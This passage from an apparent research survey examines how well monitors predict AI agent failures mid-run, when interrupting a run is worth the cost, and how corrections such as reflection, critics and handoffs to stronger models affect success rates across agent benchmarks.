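*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* illustrates the problem with two programming tasks. An agent solved one in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor could assign a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first task and 0.9 to every attempt at the second. Its AUROC over the 20 runs would be 0.90, even though it uses no information from the runs themselves and can't distinguish failed attempts from successful ones at the same task.

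In the runs the study examined, more than 99.9% of the pairs compared in an ordinary AUROC come from different tasks or different models. On one large set of coding runs, a predictor that used only the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the task scored 0.945 overall but exactly 0.5 within a single task. A monitor trained on the agent's behaviour, such as errors, repetition and message length, scored 0.52 within tasks after two turns, 0.54 after five and 0.60 after ten. On a second set of runs, from a stronger coding model, the monitor stayed at about 0.50 even after 20 turns. Classifiers using the internal activations of two other models did little better early in the run, averaging about 0.51.

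Early signs of failure may also fade as models improve. Across 17 models on a third set of tasks, the same study found a within-task AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. Li and colleagues found a hint of the opposite. Confidence halfway through a run was most informative, at 0.67, for Kimi K2.6, their most successful model. But they compared runs across questions, so Kimi's confidence may simply have tracked the difficulty of the question more closely.

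Where "halfway" through a run falls depends on the run's final length, which a live monitor can't know. One published monitor scored 0.63 when it read a quarter of each run, and 0.57 when it read a similar but fixed number of turns. Final length alone scored 0.61, which explains much of the difference. *Last Step Matters* also places its readings by final length, which would tend to make early signals look better than they are.

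Stopping runs early can save enough computation to solve more tasks, but only if the monitor is accurate enough. In the study of task difficulty, replays of recorded runs with a fixed budget showed that the monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 at the fifth turn. Existing early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55. The required AUROC depends on the tasks and the budget.

### Reports of earlier warnings

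*TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports much earlier warnings on simulated customer-service tasks. Its score at each step is the highest of four readings: how improbable the content-carrying words were, repetition, a mismatch between a tool call and its result, and a mismatch between the agent's message and the customer's reply. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the monitor flagged 68% of failed airline tasks and 97% of failed retail and telecom tasks within the first fifth of the run.

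The paper doesn't give the share of successful runs flagged by the same point, so those figures are hard to interpret. A monitor that flagged every run at the first step would catch 100% of failures. On the retail tasks, the score had an AUROC of only 0.67 even when computed from whole runs, so a threshold that catches 97% of failures that early very likely flags many successes too. The timing also depends on the final length of each run.

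Better evidence for live warnings comes from monitors that read what agents do. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to monitor systems of several agents. After every step, the model reads the log and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that names the faulty step. It had to find the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The trained model scored 66.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 14.1 for a monitor based on perplexity, a measure of average token surprise. The trained model raised false alarms on 2.4% of successful runs, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest general model they tested.

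The perplexity apparently came from the small monitoring model, so this comparison doesn't show how well the agents' own uncertainty would have worked. The false-alarm rate would also probably be higher in real use, because Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs that contained an invalid tool call or a step that didn't fit its goal, and discarded planted errors from which the agents recovered. A monitor is most likely to raise needless alarms on runs where the agent recovers. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) accounts for recovery by training its monitor on the first critical error that the agent does not correct.

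A small experiment in *Last Step Matters* compared an agent's behaviour with its stated confidence as predictors of failure. GLM-5.1 monitored GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp and rated the risk of failure from patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches. Halfway through, these ratings had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence. At the end, confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the monitor's ratings. An operator could therefore use behaviour during the run and confidence at the end, although an AUROC of 0.68 is still a weak basis for interrupting a run.

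### Restarting after a doubtful answer

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) checks the agent's confidence in its answer only after the agent has finished. If the confidence is below a threshold, the agent starts again, for up to ten attempts. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the method returns the answer with the highest confidence.

The threshold is set using a separate set of questions. It is the lowest confidence level above which answers beat the overall accuracy by a chosen relative margin. If overall accuracy is 30% and the margin is 20%, answers above the threshold must be right at least 36% of the time. The method therefore needs more confident answers to be right more often, but it doesn't need confidence to be calibrated. The models' confidence was in fact badly calibrated, and answers with a stated confidence of 90–94% were right at most 53% of the time.

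In the simplest version, the agent starts each attempt from scratch. In another, it sees its earlier low-confidence answers and must give a different answer. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp, with the average number of attempts in brackets.

| Method | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% (1) | 29.5% (1) |
| Most common of ten answers | 47.5% (10) | 36.7% (10) |
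| Ten answers weighted by confidence | 52.2% (10) | 38.7% (10) |
| Restart from nothing | 52.1% (3.8) | 41.3% (5.7) |
| Restart, avoiding earlier answers | 54.5% (3.9) | 41.8% (5.7) |
| At least one of ten answers right | 70.3% (10) | 68.6% (10) |

Restarting matched or beat voting with about half the attempts or fewer. A perfect judge of answers could add another 27 points for DeepSeek, as the last row shows. Telling the model to avoid its earlier answers didn't always help. On the Chinese questions, DeepSeek scored 54.3% with that instruction and 59.2% when it started from scratch, perhaps because the instruction sometimes ruled out a correct answer.

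Li and colleagues compared the answer-avoiding version with a method that makes the agent reflect whenever its confidence drops below 80% during the run. They counted every step, including reflections and repeated attempts. At similar step counts, restarting after the run finished was more accurate for both models and on all three benchmarks. They recommend restarting this way for web research.

The comparison changes two things at once, however, because one method acts late and starts a new attempt, while the other acts early and keeps the agent in the same conversation. Testing restarts halfway through an attempt would show how much of the advantage comes from timing. Waiting until the end also suits research, where an agent can discard a doubtful answer, better than tasks with actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

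### Errors that agents repair themselves

An early alarm can correctly flag an error and still be unnecessary, because the agent may be about to fix it. In *When to Intervene?* (October 2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues studied how often this happens. They collected 1,259 runs by agents that used desktop software or websites. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. In one run, the agent was supposed to enter a departure airport on an airline's website, but it clicked the browser's address bar by mistake and typed "SEA" there. One step later it noticed the problem, and after three more steps it reopened the site to continue.

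Agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors without help. They repaired 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The web records contain no screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some repairs there. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%.

Repairs were usually quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78. A short wait would avoid many needless interruptions. Of 100 desktop errors, agents repair about 55, at least half of them within two steps. Intervening at once would interrupt all 55 repairs, while waiting two steps would leave about 73 errors open, of which the agent would still fix about 28. Waiting is riskier when the next action can't be undone.

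Even when agents repaired every error in a task, they completed it only 60% of the time. They completed 18% of the tasks in which they repaired some errors and 21% of those in which they repaired none. Harder tasks may produce both more lasting errors and more failures, so these figures don't show how much the repairs helped.

Duan and colleagues also tried to predict whether an agent would repair an error at the moment it made one. Their predictor combined classifiers trained on past errors with a language model's judgement, based on the task and up to five recent steps. Its F1 score, averaged over repaired and unrepaired errors, was 73–74% for each of the three desktop agents. The language model alone scored between 62% and 73%. The full predictor identified 75% of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet left unrepaired, but only 59% of those that Kimi K2.5 did.

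That is useful but far from reliable. A live monitor would have a harder job, because it would first have to find the step where the error occurred, which the predictor was given. The test set had only 238 errors. The researchers didn't test any interventions, so they couldn't measure whether help would have improved the outcome for errors that agents left uncorrected.

### Why live monitoring worked in the detective game

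Live monitoring clearly helped the pairs of agents in the detective game that Barbi and colleagues built. For two of the three models, f − g was about 0.43, three times the halfway value in web research. But the monitor could give its warning as late as the turn on which an agent was about to accuse a suspect, which is much like reading a research agent's confidence in its final answer. A late warning also did little harm, because every restart began a fresh game.

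The game was easier to monitor in other ways too. The training and test games had the same rules, so the monitor didn't have to handle new kinds of task. A false answer also stayed in the conversation, whereas a web agent can abandon a bad search.

In long tasks with several agents, one agent's mistake might persist because the others build on it, or another agent might correct it a few steps later. Early warnings would be more useful in the first case. Measuring the agents' uncertainty at fixed steps throughout several attempts at each task would help show which case is more common.

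## When a likely failure is worth interrupting

Statisticians solved simpler versions of the decision to interrupt a run long before language models existed, and their rules account for factors that a failure forecast leaves out. Each agent experiment in this section used a single agent with an outside monitor or reviewer.

### Declining at a fixed cost

The simplest case is a system that can either answer a question or decline. Chow described the best rule for it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining always costs c. If the system's best answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should answer only when

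p > 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the system should answer when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%, as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold. If some mistakes are worse than others, the system should decline when its expected loss from answering reaches c, as *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) explains.

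Lin and colleagues give the direct equivalent for agents, a rule that lets a run continue while its estimated chance of success is at least 1 − c and otherwise stops it. The rule applies the same penalty for stopping at every point in every run, even though an agent that stops after moving half of a customer's files leaves more to clean up than one that stops before moving any.

### Handing over to someone better

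Often the alternative to continuing is to pass the work to a stronger model or a person. *Learning to defer* is the study of when to do this. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that if asking is free, a system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, added a cost c for calling a second model. The best rule is then to hand over when

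P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > c

Suppose c is 0.1. On one question, the first model has a 50% chance of being right and the second has a 55% chance. The gain of 0.05 is less than c, so handing over isn't worthwhile. On another question, the chances are 70% and 95%, so handing over is worthwhile, even though the first model is less uncertain about this one.

A threshold on the first model's confidence is still optimal if ranking questions by that confidence gives the same order as ranking them by the gap between the models. This holds, for example, when the second model is equally reliable on every question. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that plain confidence thresholds often work remarkably well in practice. They can fail when the second model is a specialist, because the first model then hands over questions outside the specialist's field. They also waste money when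 neither model can do better than chance. An agent can waste money in the same way by passing an ambiguous request to a stronger model, since that model can't determine which meaning the user intended either.

### Intervention advantage

The same comparison works in the middle of a run, where it gives the intervention advantage. If Q is the expected final result of an action, after costs and given everything that has happened so far, the advantage is

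A = Q(intervene) − Q(continue)

When several interventions are available, the monitor should choose the action with the highest Q.

Two runs can have the same risk of failure but very different advantages, so no threshold on risk can separate them. Suppose one agent has opened the wrong file, another has emailed the wrong recipient, and each has an 80% chance of failing. A correction subtracts 0.05 from a run's value, on a scale where success is worth 1. Pointing out the wrong file raises the chance of success from 20% to 90%, so the advantage is 0.90 − 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.65. A correction can't recall the email, so the second run's chance of success stays at 20% and the advantage is −0.05.

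Intervening whenever risk exceeds a threshold gives the right decisions if the advantage of intervening changes from negative to positive only once as risk increases. This is true under Chow's assumptions, because stopping has a fixed value while the value of continuing falls as risk rises. This condition can fail when intervention can no longer help the riskiest runs.

### The break-even point

Suppose that an interruption rescues a share r of the runs that would have failed and ruins a share h of those that would have succeeded. For a run with failure probability p, interrupting changes the chance of success by

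p × r − (1 − p) × h

Ignoring costs, the interruption therefore pays when

p > h / (h + r)

With r = 0.2 and h = 0.1, the break-even point is one third. With r = 0.1 and h = 0.3, it is three quarters, so the monitor should leave some runs alone even though they will probably fail. If each interruption also carries a fixed penalty c, the break-even point becomes (h + c) / (h + r). A penalty of 0.05 raises the first break-even point from one third to one half.

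For restarts in the detective game, r is the usual success rate s and h is 1 − s. The break-even point is then 1 − s, which matches the earlier rule.

If r and h are the same for every run, the advantage rises steadily with p, and a threshold at the break-even point is optimal. But suppose that r and h vary and that an interruption carries a penalty of 0.05. Interrupting a run with a 60% risk of failure, r = 0.3 and h = 0.1 gains 0.09. Interrupting a run with a 95% risk, r = 0.02 and h = 0.1 loses about 0.04. A monitor that interrupts every run above a risk threshold can't interrupt the first run without also interrupting the second.

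### An accurate critic that did harm

Vasudev and colleagues derived this break-even formula and tested it with three agents, based on Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. Their critic was a fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters. When it estimated the probability of failure at above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's latest action and let it retry (a *rollback*) or kept the action and added a warning. The researchers tried both responses with and without rescaling the critic's probabilities. Each run allowed up to 15 actions and three interventions.

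The table shows success rates without the critic and with the best of these four versions. HotpotQA contains questions that need several facts, GAIA contains general research tasks with tools, and ALFWorld is the simulated household.

| Tasks | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (100 tasks) | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
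| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The critic never improved results on HotpotQA or GAIA. Changing the threshold didn't help either. With Qwen on HotpotQA, six thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9 gave success rates of 43% to 54%, all below the 57% without a critic.

The researchers also calculated how well rollback would have done on HotpotQA if it had affected only the runs that would otherwise fail. Comparing these upper limits with the actual results gives rough estimates of r and h.

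| Agent | Failure rate | Rescued (r) | Ruined (h) | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43% | 18% | 18% | about 50% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 16% | 9% | about 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36% | 11% | 46% | about 81% |

All three agents failed less often than their break-even rate, so the critic did net harm. This result follows arithmetically and is not a successful prediction, because r and h come from the same runs. The paper's appendix gives separate counts of rescued and ruined tasks, but these imply a 14-point gain for GLM and almost no change for MiniMax, which contradicts the results above. The counts also don't support the appendix's claim that MiniMax lost 7.3 tasks for each one rescued.

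The live critic also seems to have been much less selective than its AUROC of 0.94 suggests. In one set of 100 HotpotQA tasks, Qwen failed 42 without help, but 78 tasks received three or more interventions. The critic therefore interrupted at least 36 of the 58 tasks that Qwen would have completed. Random interruptions at the same rate gave 49% success, compared with 51% for the critic. Many of the critic's alarms were false, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of an accurate alarm.

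Better alarms would still have had limited value. Even with perfect knowledge of which HotpotQA runs would fail, rollback would have added only 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11 points, but that requires a perfect judge of finished answers.

The harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. Asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen immediately had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic interrupted, Qwen began searching, and the critic kept interrupting until Qwen ran out of steps without answering. On HotpotQA, the share of MiniMax's runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

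Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating p, r and h on a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching on a monitor. Their 50-task ALFWorld pilot gave r ≈ 12% and h ≈ 56%, for a break-even failure rate of about 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so they predicted a benefit, and the full test found a gain of 2.8 points. This evidence is modest, because the gain came from the best of four versions and the researchers treat it as directional. The estimate of h also rested on very few successful runs, since the agent succeeded in only about one task in nine.

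### Learning from the results of interventions

A monitor can instead learn to predict what an intervention would achieve at each point in a run. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs by two small agents, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, up to a chosen step. From the same state, they let the agent continue, handed the task to the simulator's built-in planner, or quit. They scored success as 1, failure as -1 and quitting as 0, then subtracted 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 for each further step.

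They then trained simple models on 26 features of the run so far, such as the step number, the type of action and the agent's stated confidence. They varied the quantity to predict and kept the features, type of model and method for choosing thresholds the same. The last row of the table uses two predictions and a rule for comparing them. *Regret* is the average number of points lost compared with the best action in hindsight.

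| What the model learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the run would fail if it continued | 0.513 |
| Points earned by continuing | 0.451 |
| Advantage of a handoff over continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether a handoff would succeed | 0.124 |
| Points earned by a handoff | 0.094 |
| Points earned by each, predicted separately | 0.069 |

Predicting only the advantage of a handoff over continuing wasn't the best choice, because the monitor could also quit. A handoff may be better than continuing even when both are worse than quitting, and the difference between the two isn't enough to detect that.

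Among states with a failure score above 0.7, a handoff was the best action in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. The failure score did not distinguish between these two groups, and recalibration can't separate them. Rescaling the agent's stated confidence cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not reduce regret.

The failure score did poorly partly because the researchers chose its thresholds using very few examples. In a related comparison, they chose the thresholds and the order of actions using the test results, which reduced the failure score's regret to 0.275. A single score trained on intervention results still did better, at 0.229, without this advantage. The failure score therefore lacks information that matters, but this probably explains only part of the gap between 0.513 and 0.094.

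The researchers also tested live monitors on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over after a handoff.

| Policy | Success | Handoffs | Quit | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 24% | 0% | 0% | −0.72 |
| Always hand off | 40% | 100% | 0% | −0.39 |
| Monitor trained on failures | 37% | 48% | 27% | −0.15 |
| Monitor trained on intervention results | 45% | 35% | 28% | 0.02 |
| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | 100% | −0.01 |

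Training on intervention results produced more successes with fewer handoffs. The researchers' scoring was harsh, subtracting as many points for a failure as it added for a success. On that scale, the best monitor still scored only 0.03 points higher than quitting immediately, so an operator who valued the tasks this way would gain little from running the agent.

The advantage over failure prediction was smaller elsewhere. Regret fell by 0.076 in ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments, by 0.029 on school maths, and by 0.019 on HotpotQA, though the HotpotQA result could be due to chance. For both sets of questions, the intervention made the same model work out its answer again, and a better monitor is of little use if the available correction is weak. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct answer instead, the gain on maths rose from 0.028 to 0.127.

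Collecting results for both continuing and intervening took about twice as long as collecting them for continuing alone. In a separate test with four possible actions, running only a quarter of the extra replays, chosen where the model was least certain, kept 92% of the benefit.

### Experiments without replays

Many real tasks can't be replayed from the middle. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) instead randomly chose which of an agent's proposed tool calls a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, would review before they ran. Comparing the final results of reviewed and unreviewed calls of the same type shows how much a review helps. The method doesn't require access to the agent's internals.

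The effect of review varied within broad groups of calls. On simulated phone tasks, reviewing GPT-5 nano's time and calculation calls raised the score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). For the calls in that group that built a timestamp from a date and time, the gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The researchers examined 49 groups without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some apparent effects may be due to chance. They recommend confirming promising groups in a new experiment.

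Sawarni and colleagues also used the randomized data to predict the effect of nine fixed rules in online retail, such as reviewing every request for order details. They then ran each rule 456 times. For eight of the nine, the measured gain fell within the predicted 95% interval. An operator could use this method on live tasks if leaving some calls unreviewed is acceptable. For a team of agents, the operator would have to measure the team's final result, because correcting one agent changes what the others read.

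Annotators can instead judge whether an intervention would have helped. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trained a monitor for coding agents on such judgements, which took into account whether the agent could recover alone. This avoids running the agent both with and without the intervention, but the effect of intervening is judged rather than measured.

### Intervening now or waiting

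A positive intervention advantage doesn't mean that now is the best time to act. Suppose success is worth 1 and there is a 30% chance that an agent has opened the wrong file. A check always fixes the problem but reduces the final value by 0.05. If the monitor waits, the next step will reveal whether the file is wrong, and an error will waste that step, which reduces the value by 0.01. Checking now has an expected value of 0.95, compared with 0.70 for never checking. But waiting is worth 1 − 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.982, because the monitor then checks only if the file is wrong.

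If the agent is instead about to send an email that has a 30% chance of going to the wrong person, waiting is worth only 0.70, because the next step would reveal a mistake too late to fix it. The monitor should therefore compare intervening now with waiting one step and then making the best choice still available. Lin and colleagues call this an optimal-stopping problem. The replays by Zhang and colleagues compared a handoff with letting the agent continue to the end, so they didn't measure the value of waiting.

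Language models may tend to step in too soon. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), models acting as teachers often interrupted early, even when the student would have reached the right answer. On brain teasers, human teachers waited longer.

Delaying intervention isn't always better, though. With Qwen on HotpotQA, Vasudev and colleagues got 53% success when they allowed rollbacks only after step 5, and 51% when the critic could act at any time. But in ALFWorld, allowing only late interventions removed the benefit. The agent succeeded 4.3% of the time with rollbacks and 5.8% with warnings, compared with 5.8% when it worked alone.

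Lin and colleagues describe *capability gating*, which blocks whole classes of risky action in advance, so an operator doesn't have to rely on a well-timed alarm to stop an irreversible one. For example, an agent could read and draft emails freely but need approval to send one, however confident it was.

### When a risk threshold is enough

Setting a risk threshold requires only records of past runs and their outcomes. Estimating intervention advantage requires experiments with each correction, and the results may not apply to another agent. A threshold is often good enough when the intervention uses few resources and does no harm. With h = 0, the break-even risk is c / r. If c = 0.01 for running a set of existing tests, and doing so rescues 20% of failing runs (r = 0.2), the tests are worthwhile whenever the risk of failure exceeds 5%, and a rough forecast is enough to make that decision.

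Simple triggers can also provide much of the benefit of more frequent guidance. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) found that most guidance didn't change what the agent was about to do. Giving the agent only the guidance that predicted a pitfall kept most of the benefit at much lower cost.

There is also a theoretical case for uncertainty thresholds. *Test-time Prompt Intervention* (2025) argues that a model with low entropy has probably already chosen the best action, so forcing a different one is redundant or harmful. This argument holds only if confident choices are usually right.

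A threshold can also help before the run begins. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* notes that a signal that measures only task difficulty can still guide which model to use or whether to attempt the task. Choosing a stronger model at the start avoids the risk of ruining partly finished work by interrupting it.

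## Automated corrections and where in a run they help

A monitor that interrupts a run also needs to give the agent something useful. Vasudev and colleagues tested, among other interventions, a bare warning that the run would probably fail. On HotpotQA, agents that received this warning succeeded 2.5 to 3.5 points less often than agents whose last action the monitor undid. The corrections below give the agent more than a warning. The results come from single agents, except in the final part, which covers teams.

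### Four corrections

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li and colleagues gave four corrections a common form to compare them. Each correction reads the task and the run so far and adds one message to the agent's context before its next step. The agent then continues as usual.

Suppose that an agent has to split a restaurant bill through a payment app, and has assumed without checking that four people came.

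- **Reflection.** The agent's own model lists what the task requires, marks each item as confirmed, assumed or missing, and names the first gap to close. Here it should mark the number of guests as an assumption. The message also tells the agent to reflect in this way before every later action.
- **Critic feedback.** A critic inspects a copy of the apps, where it may read but not change anything. It could find five names on the guest list and send a corrected next step. If it finds nothing wrong, it sends nothing.
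- **Stronger-model assistance.** A more capable model writes the next action, and the agent has to run it exactly as written.
- **Memory-based guidance.** An advisor compares the run with a note of mistakes the agent has often made on other tasks. It sends a diagnosis and up to three actions, with the note attached.

Reflection adds no new facts, so it helps only if the agent already has what it needs to notice the mistake. The other corrections add evidence from the environment, a better model's judgement, or experience of past failures.

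### Reflecting when confidence is low

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* uses stated confidence to trigger reflection. At every step the agent gives its confidence and a short explanation of its doubts. If the confidence is below a threshold, the agent discards its proposed action, and a new prompt asks it to address those doubts. It samples three new proposals, each with its own confidence, and scores each action a by

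S(a) = (sum of the confidences of the proposals for a) / 3

Suppose two proposals are to open a drawer, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.6, and one is to go to the desk, with a confidence of 0.95. Opening the drawer scores 0.43 and going to the desk scores 0.32, so the agent opens the drawer. The agent also keeps its past confidence and explanations in its context, which may make it more cautious later.

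The table shows success rates on 140 tasks each from ALFWorld, the simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated online store.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflection at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Vote among six proposals at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Past doubts kept in context, no reflection | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection when confidence is low | 72.9% | 38.6% |
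| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Reflection accounts for most of the gain. Reflecting selectively beat reflecting at every step, but the selective version also sampled three proposals and could revise each one several times, while the constant version checked its action once. The advantage could therefore come from better timing, a better form of reflection, or both.

On ALFWorld, the full method rescued 14.3% of all tasks, or 39% of the runs that would have failed. It ruined 3.6% of all tasks, or 6% of the runs that would have succeeded. By the break-even formula, such a correction raises the overall success rate whenever the agent fails more than about 13% of the time, and this agent failed 36% of the time.

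In one of the lost tasks, the agent had correctly found a pen on a desk, but its confidence was slightly too low, so it had to reflect. It then wondered whether the pen was a pencil, searched a drawer and ran out of steps. Reflection could also make an agent more confident in a wrong plan. Confidence often rose more in runs that went on to fail than in runs that succeeded, partly because successful runs started near the maximum. High confidence after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the correction worked.

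In a separate ALFWorld test, more frequent reflection helped only up to a point. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 increased the share of steps with reflection from 36% to 77% and the success rate from 87.9% to 92.1%. Raising it to 0.95 increased reflection to 83% of steps, but the success rate fell to 90.0%.

### Passing a step to a stronger model

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) gave an agent two models. The smaller model reasons about each step and proposes an action. If the average surprise of the action's tokens exceeds a threshold, the larger model reasons from scratch and writes the action instead. The monitor ignores uncertainty in the reasoning because it was less informative. When another model judged steps as good or bad, token entropy separated the two with an AUROC of 0.71 when measured on the action and 0.60 when measured on the reasoning.

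The researchers chose a threshold that would call the larger model about five times per run. The table shows results on 400 ALFWorld tasks.

| Models | Success | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9 |
| Qwen3-80B, GPT-5.2 at random steps | 77.0% | $14 |
| Qwen3-80B, GPT-5.2 at uncertain steps | 80.8% | $16 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | about $45 |

The mixed agent matched GPT-5.2 while making about 15% as many calls to it, at roughly a third of the cost. But calling GPT-5.2 at random steps was enough to gain 8.7 of the 12.5 points. The other 3.8 points are only slightly larger than the margin of error, although choosing steps by perplexity also beat choosing them at random with the other pairs of models. In MiniGrid, where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the mixed agent succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 93% for random calls and 99% for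 GPT-5.2 alone.

In ALFWorld, the calls to the larger model clustered late in the run. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the cheap model becomes more uncertain the further it goes down a bad path. The larger model then has to read a longer history, which makes each call more expensive, and it has fewer steps left to recover.

### When uncertainty predicts harm

Both methods assume that help is worth more when uncertainty is higher. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* for a correction that tries several actions and picks the best. They measured the correlation between entropy and the benefit of this extra search. A positive correlation means the search helped more when entropy was high.

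| Tasks | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-fact questions) | −0.33 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| APPS (programming) | +0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| WebShop | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.29 |

The sign changed between tasks and even between models on the same task. The researchers explain this with two kinds of uncertain step. An agent may have several workable options, in which case comparing them helps. Or it may lack the evidence to choose, in which case more search can build on the same misleading information. If p is the share of steps of the second kind, the overall correlation is roughly

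β − (α + β)p

where β is the strength of the positive relation and α that of the negative one. With β = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the correlation is positive when p is below 0.375 and negative above it. A model that already knows the relevant facts has a lower p, which could explain why the sign depends on the model.

Support for this explanation is mixed. Adding the correct evidence to HotpotQA prompts raised the correlation from −0.04 to +0.31, as predicted. Restricting the available evidence should have lowered the correlation, but it also raised it, to +0.12.

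Their method, **DIAL**, learns from data whether high or low values of a signal favor searching. At randomly chosen steps, it runs both the agent's own action and the action found by search from the same state, and records which does better. It then uses these results to train a simple classifier that decides when to search, based on features such as entropy and the step number. DIAL had the best or joint-best success rate in 16 of 18 combinations of task and model. Reversing its learned weights cut success on HotpotQA from 95% to 58%.

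Li and colleagues point out that the search ranked actions using the environment's own scoring function, so those success rates don't show what an operator could expect. DIAL also didn't always learn when not to intervene. With DIAL, the Qwen3-4B agent succeeded on 23.3% of Plancraft's crafting puzzles, which was better than with the other triggers but worse than the 29.8% it achieved without any search.

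### Correcting every step of every run

Testing a whole method shows whether it helps, but not whether it picked the right run, the right step or the right correction. To separate these choices, Li and colleagues tried each of the four corrections at every step except the last in 1,864 runs. Letting the agent finish each time produced about 82,000 continuations. The result is a *stepwise outcome table*, which records the change in the final score for each combination:

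Δ = score with the correction − score without it

The agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, worked on ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld. In AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate simulated phone apps. At every step, the researchers computed 14 uncertainty signals from the agent's token probabilities, including entropy and P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that its output is right.

**Whether to correct.** On completed AppWorld runs, a classifier using all 14 signals detected failures with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen, so it would also flag many successful runs. Correcting successful runs at a random step lowered their average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this drop comes from replaying the runs, because a replay can turn out differently even without a correction, and a successful run's score cannot rise.

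The signals that best detected failing runs weren't the best at finding the steps in those runs where a correction would help. The two rankings of signals had a correlation of −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. P(True) was the most consistent at finding those steps, but it was among the weakest failure detectors for Gemma and did worse than chance for Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.44.

For memory-based guidance, even the best signal, P(True), was a poor guide to which steps in a run benefited most. The researchers ranked each run's steps by each signal and by measured benefit, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. P(True) had a median of only 0.15 for both agents. Every signal had a negative correlation in at least a quarter of the runs.

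Finding the mistake doesn't identify the best step to correct. In AppWorld runs that a correction could save, the most helpful steps to correct were in the middle, while the first step that a judge marked as wrong was typically in the last third. Corrections also helped less at steps judged wrong than at steps judged right. This may be because an agent can make a choice that looks reasonable but causes trouble later, and advice is most useful before the agent acts on that choice.

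**Which correction to use.** The four corrections overlapped moderately in which runs they could save (correlations of 0.17 to 0.66 between their best results) but barely in which step was best (0.02 to 0.19). For Gemma, high entropy had opposite implications for memory-based guidance and stronger-model assistance, as it was a good sign for one and a bad sign for the other. A step that suits one correction may therefore be a bad place for another.

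### Learning the value of a correction

Li and colleagues used the table to train **VoS** (Value of Steering), a monitor that predicts Δ at each step from the 14 signals and the step number. After a run, but before anyone accepts the result, VoS can go back to the step with the highest predicted value. It can also intervene during a run, at the first step where the prediction reaches a threshold. In the main tests, it corrected each run at most once, always with memory-based guidance.

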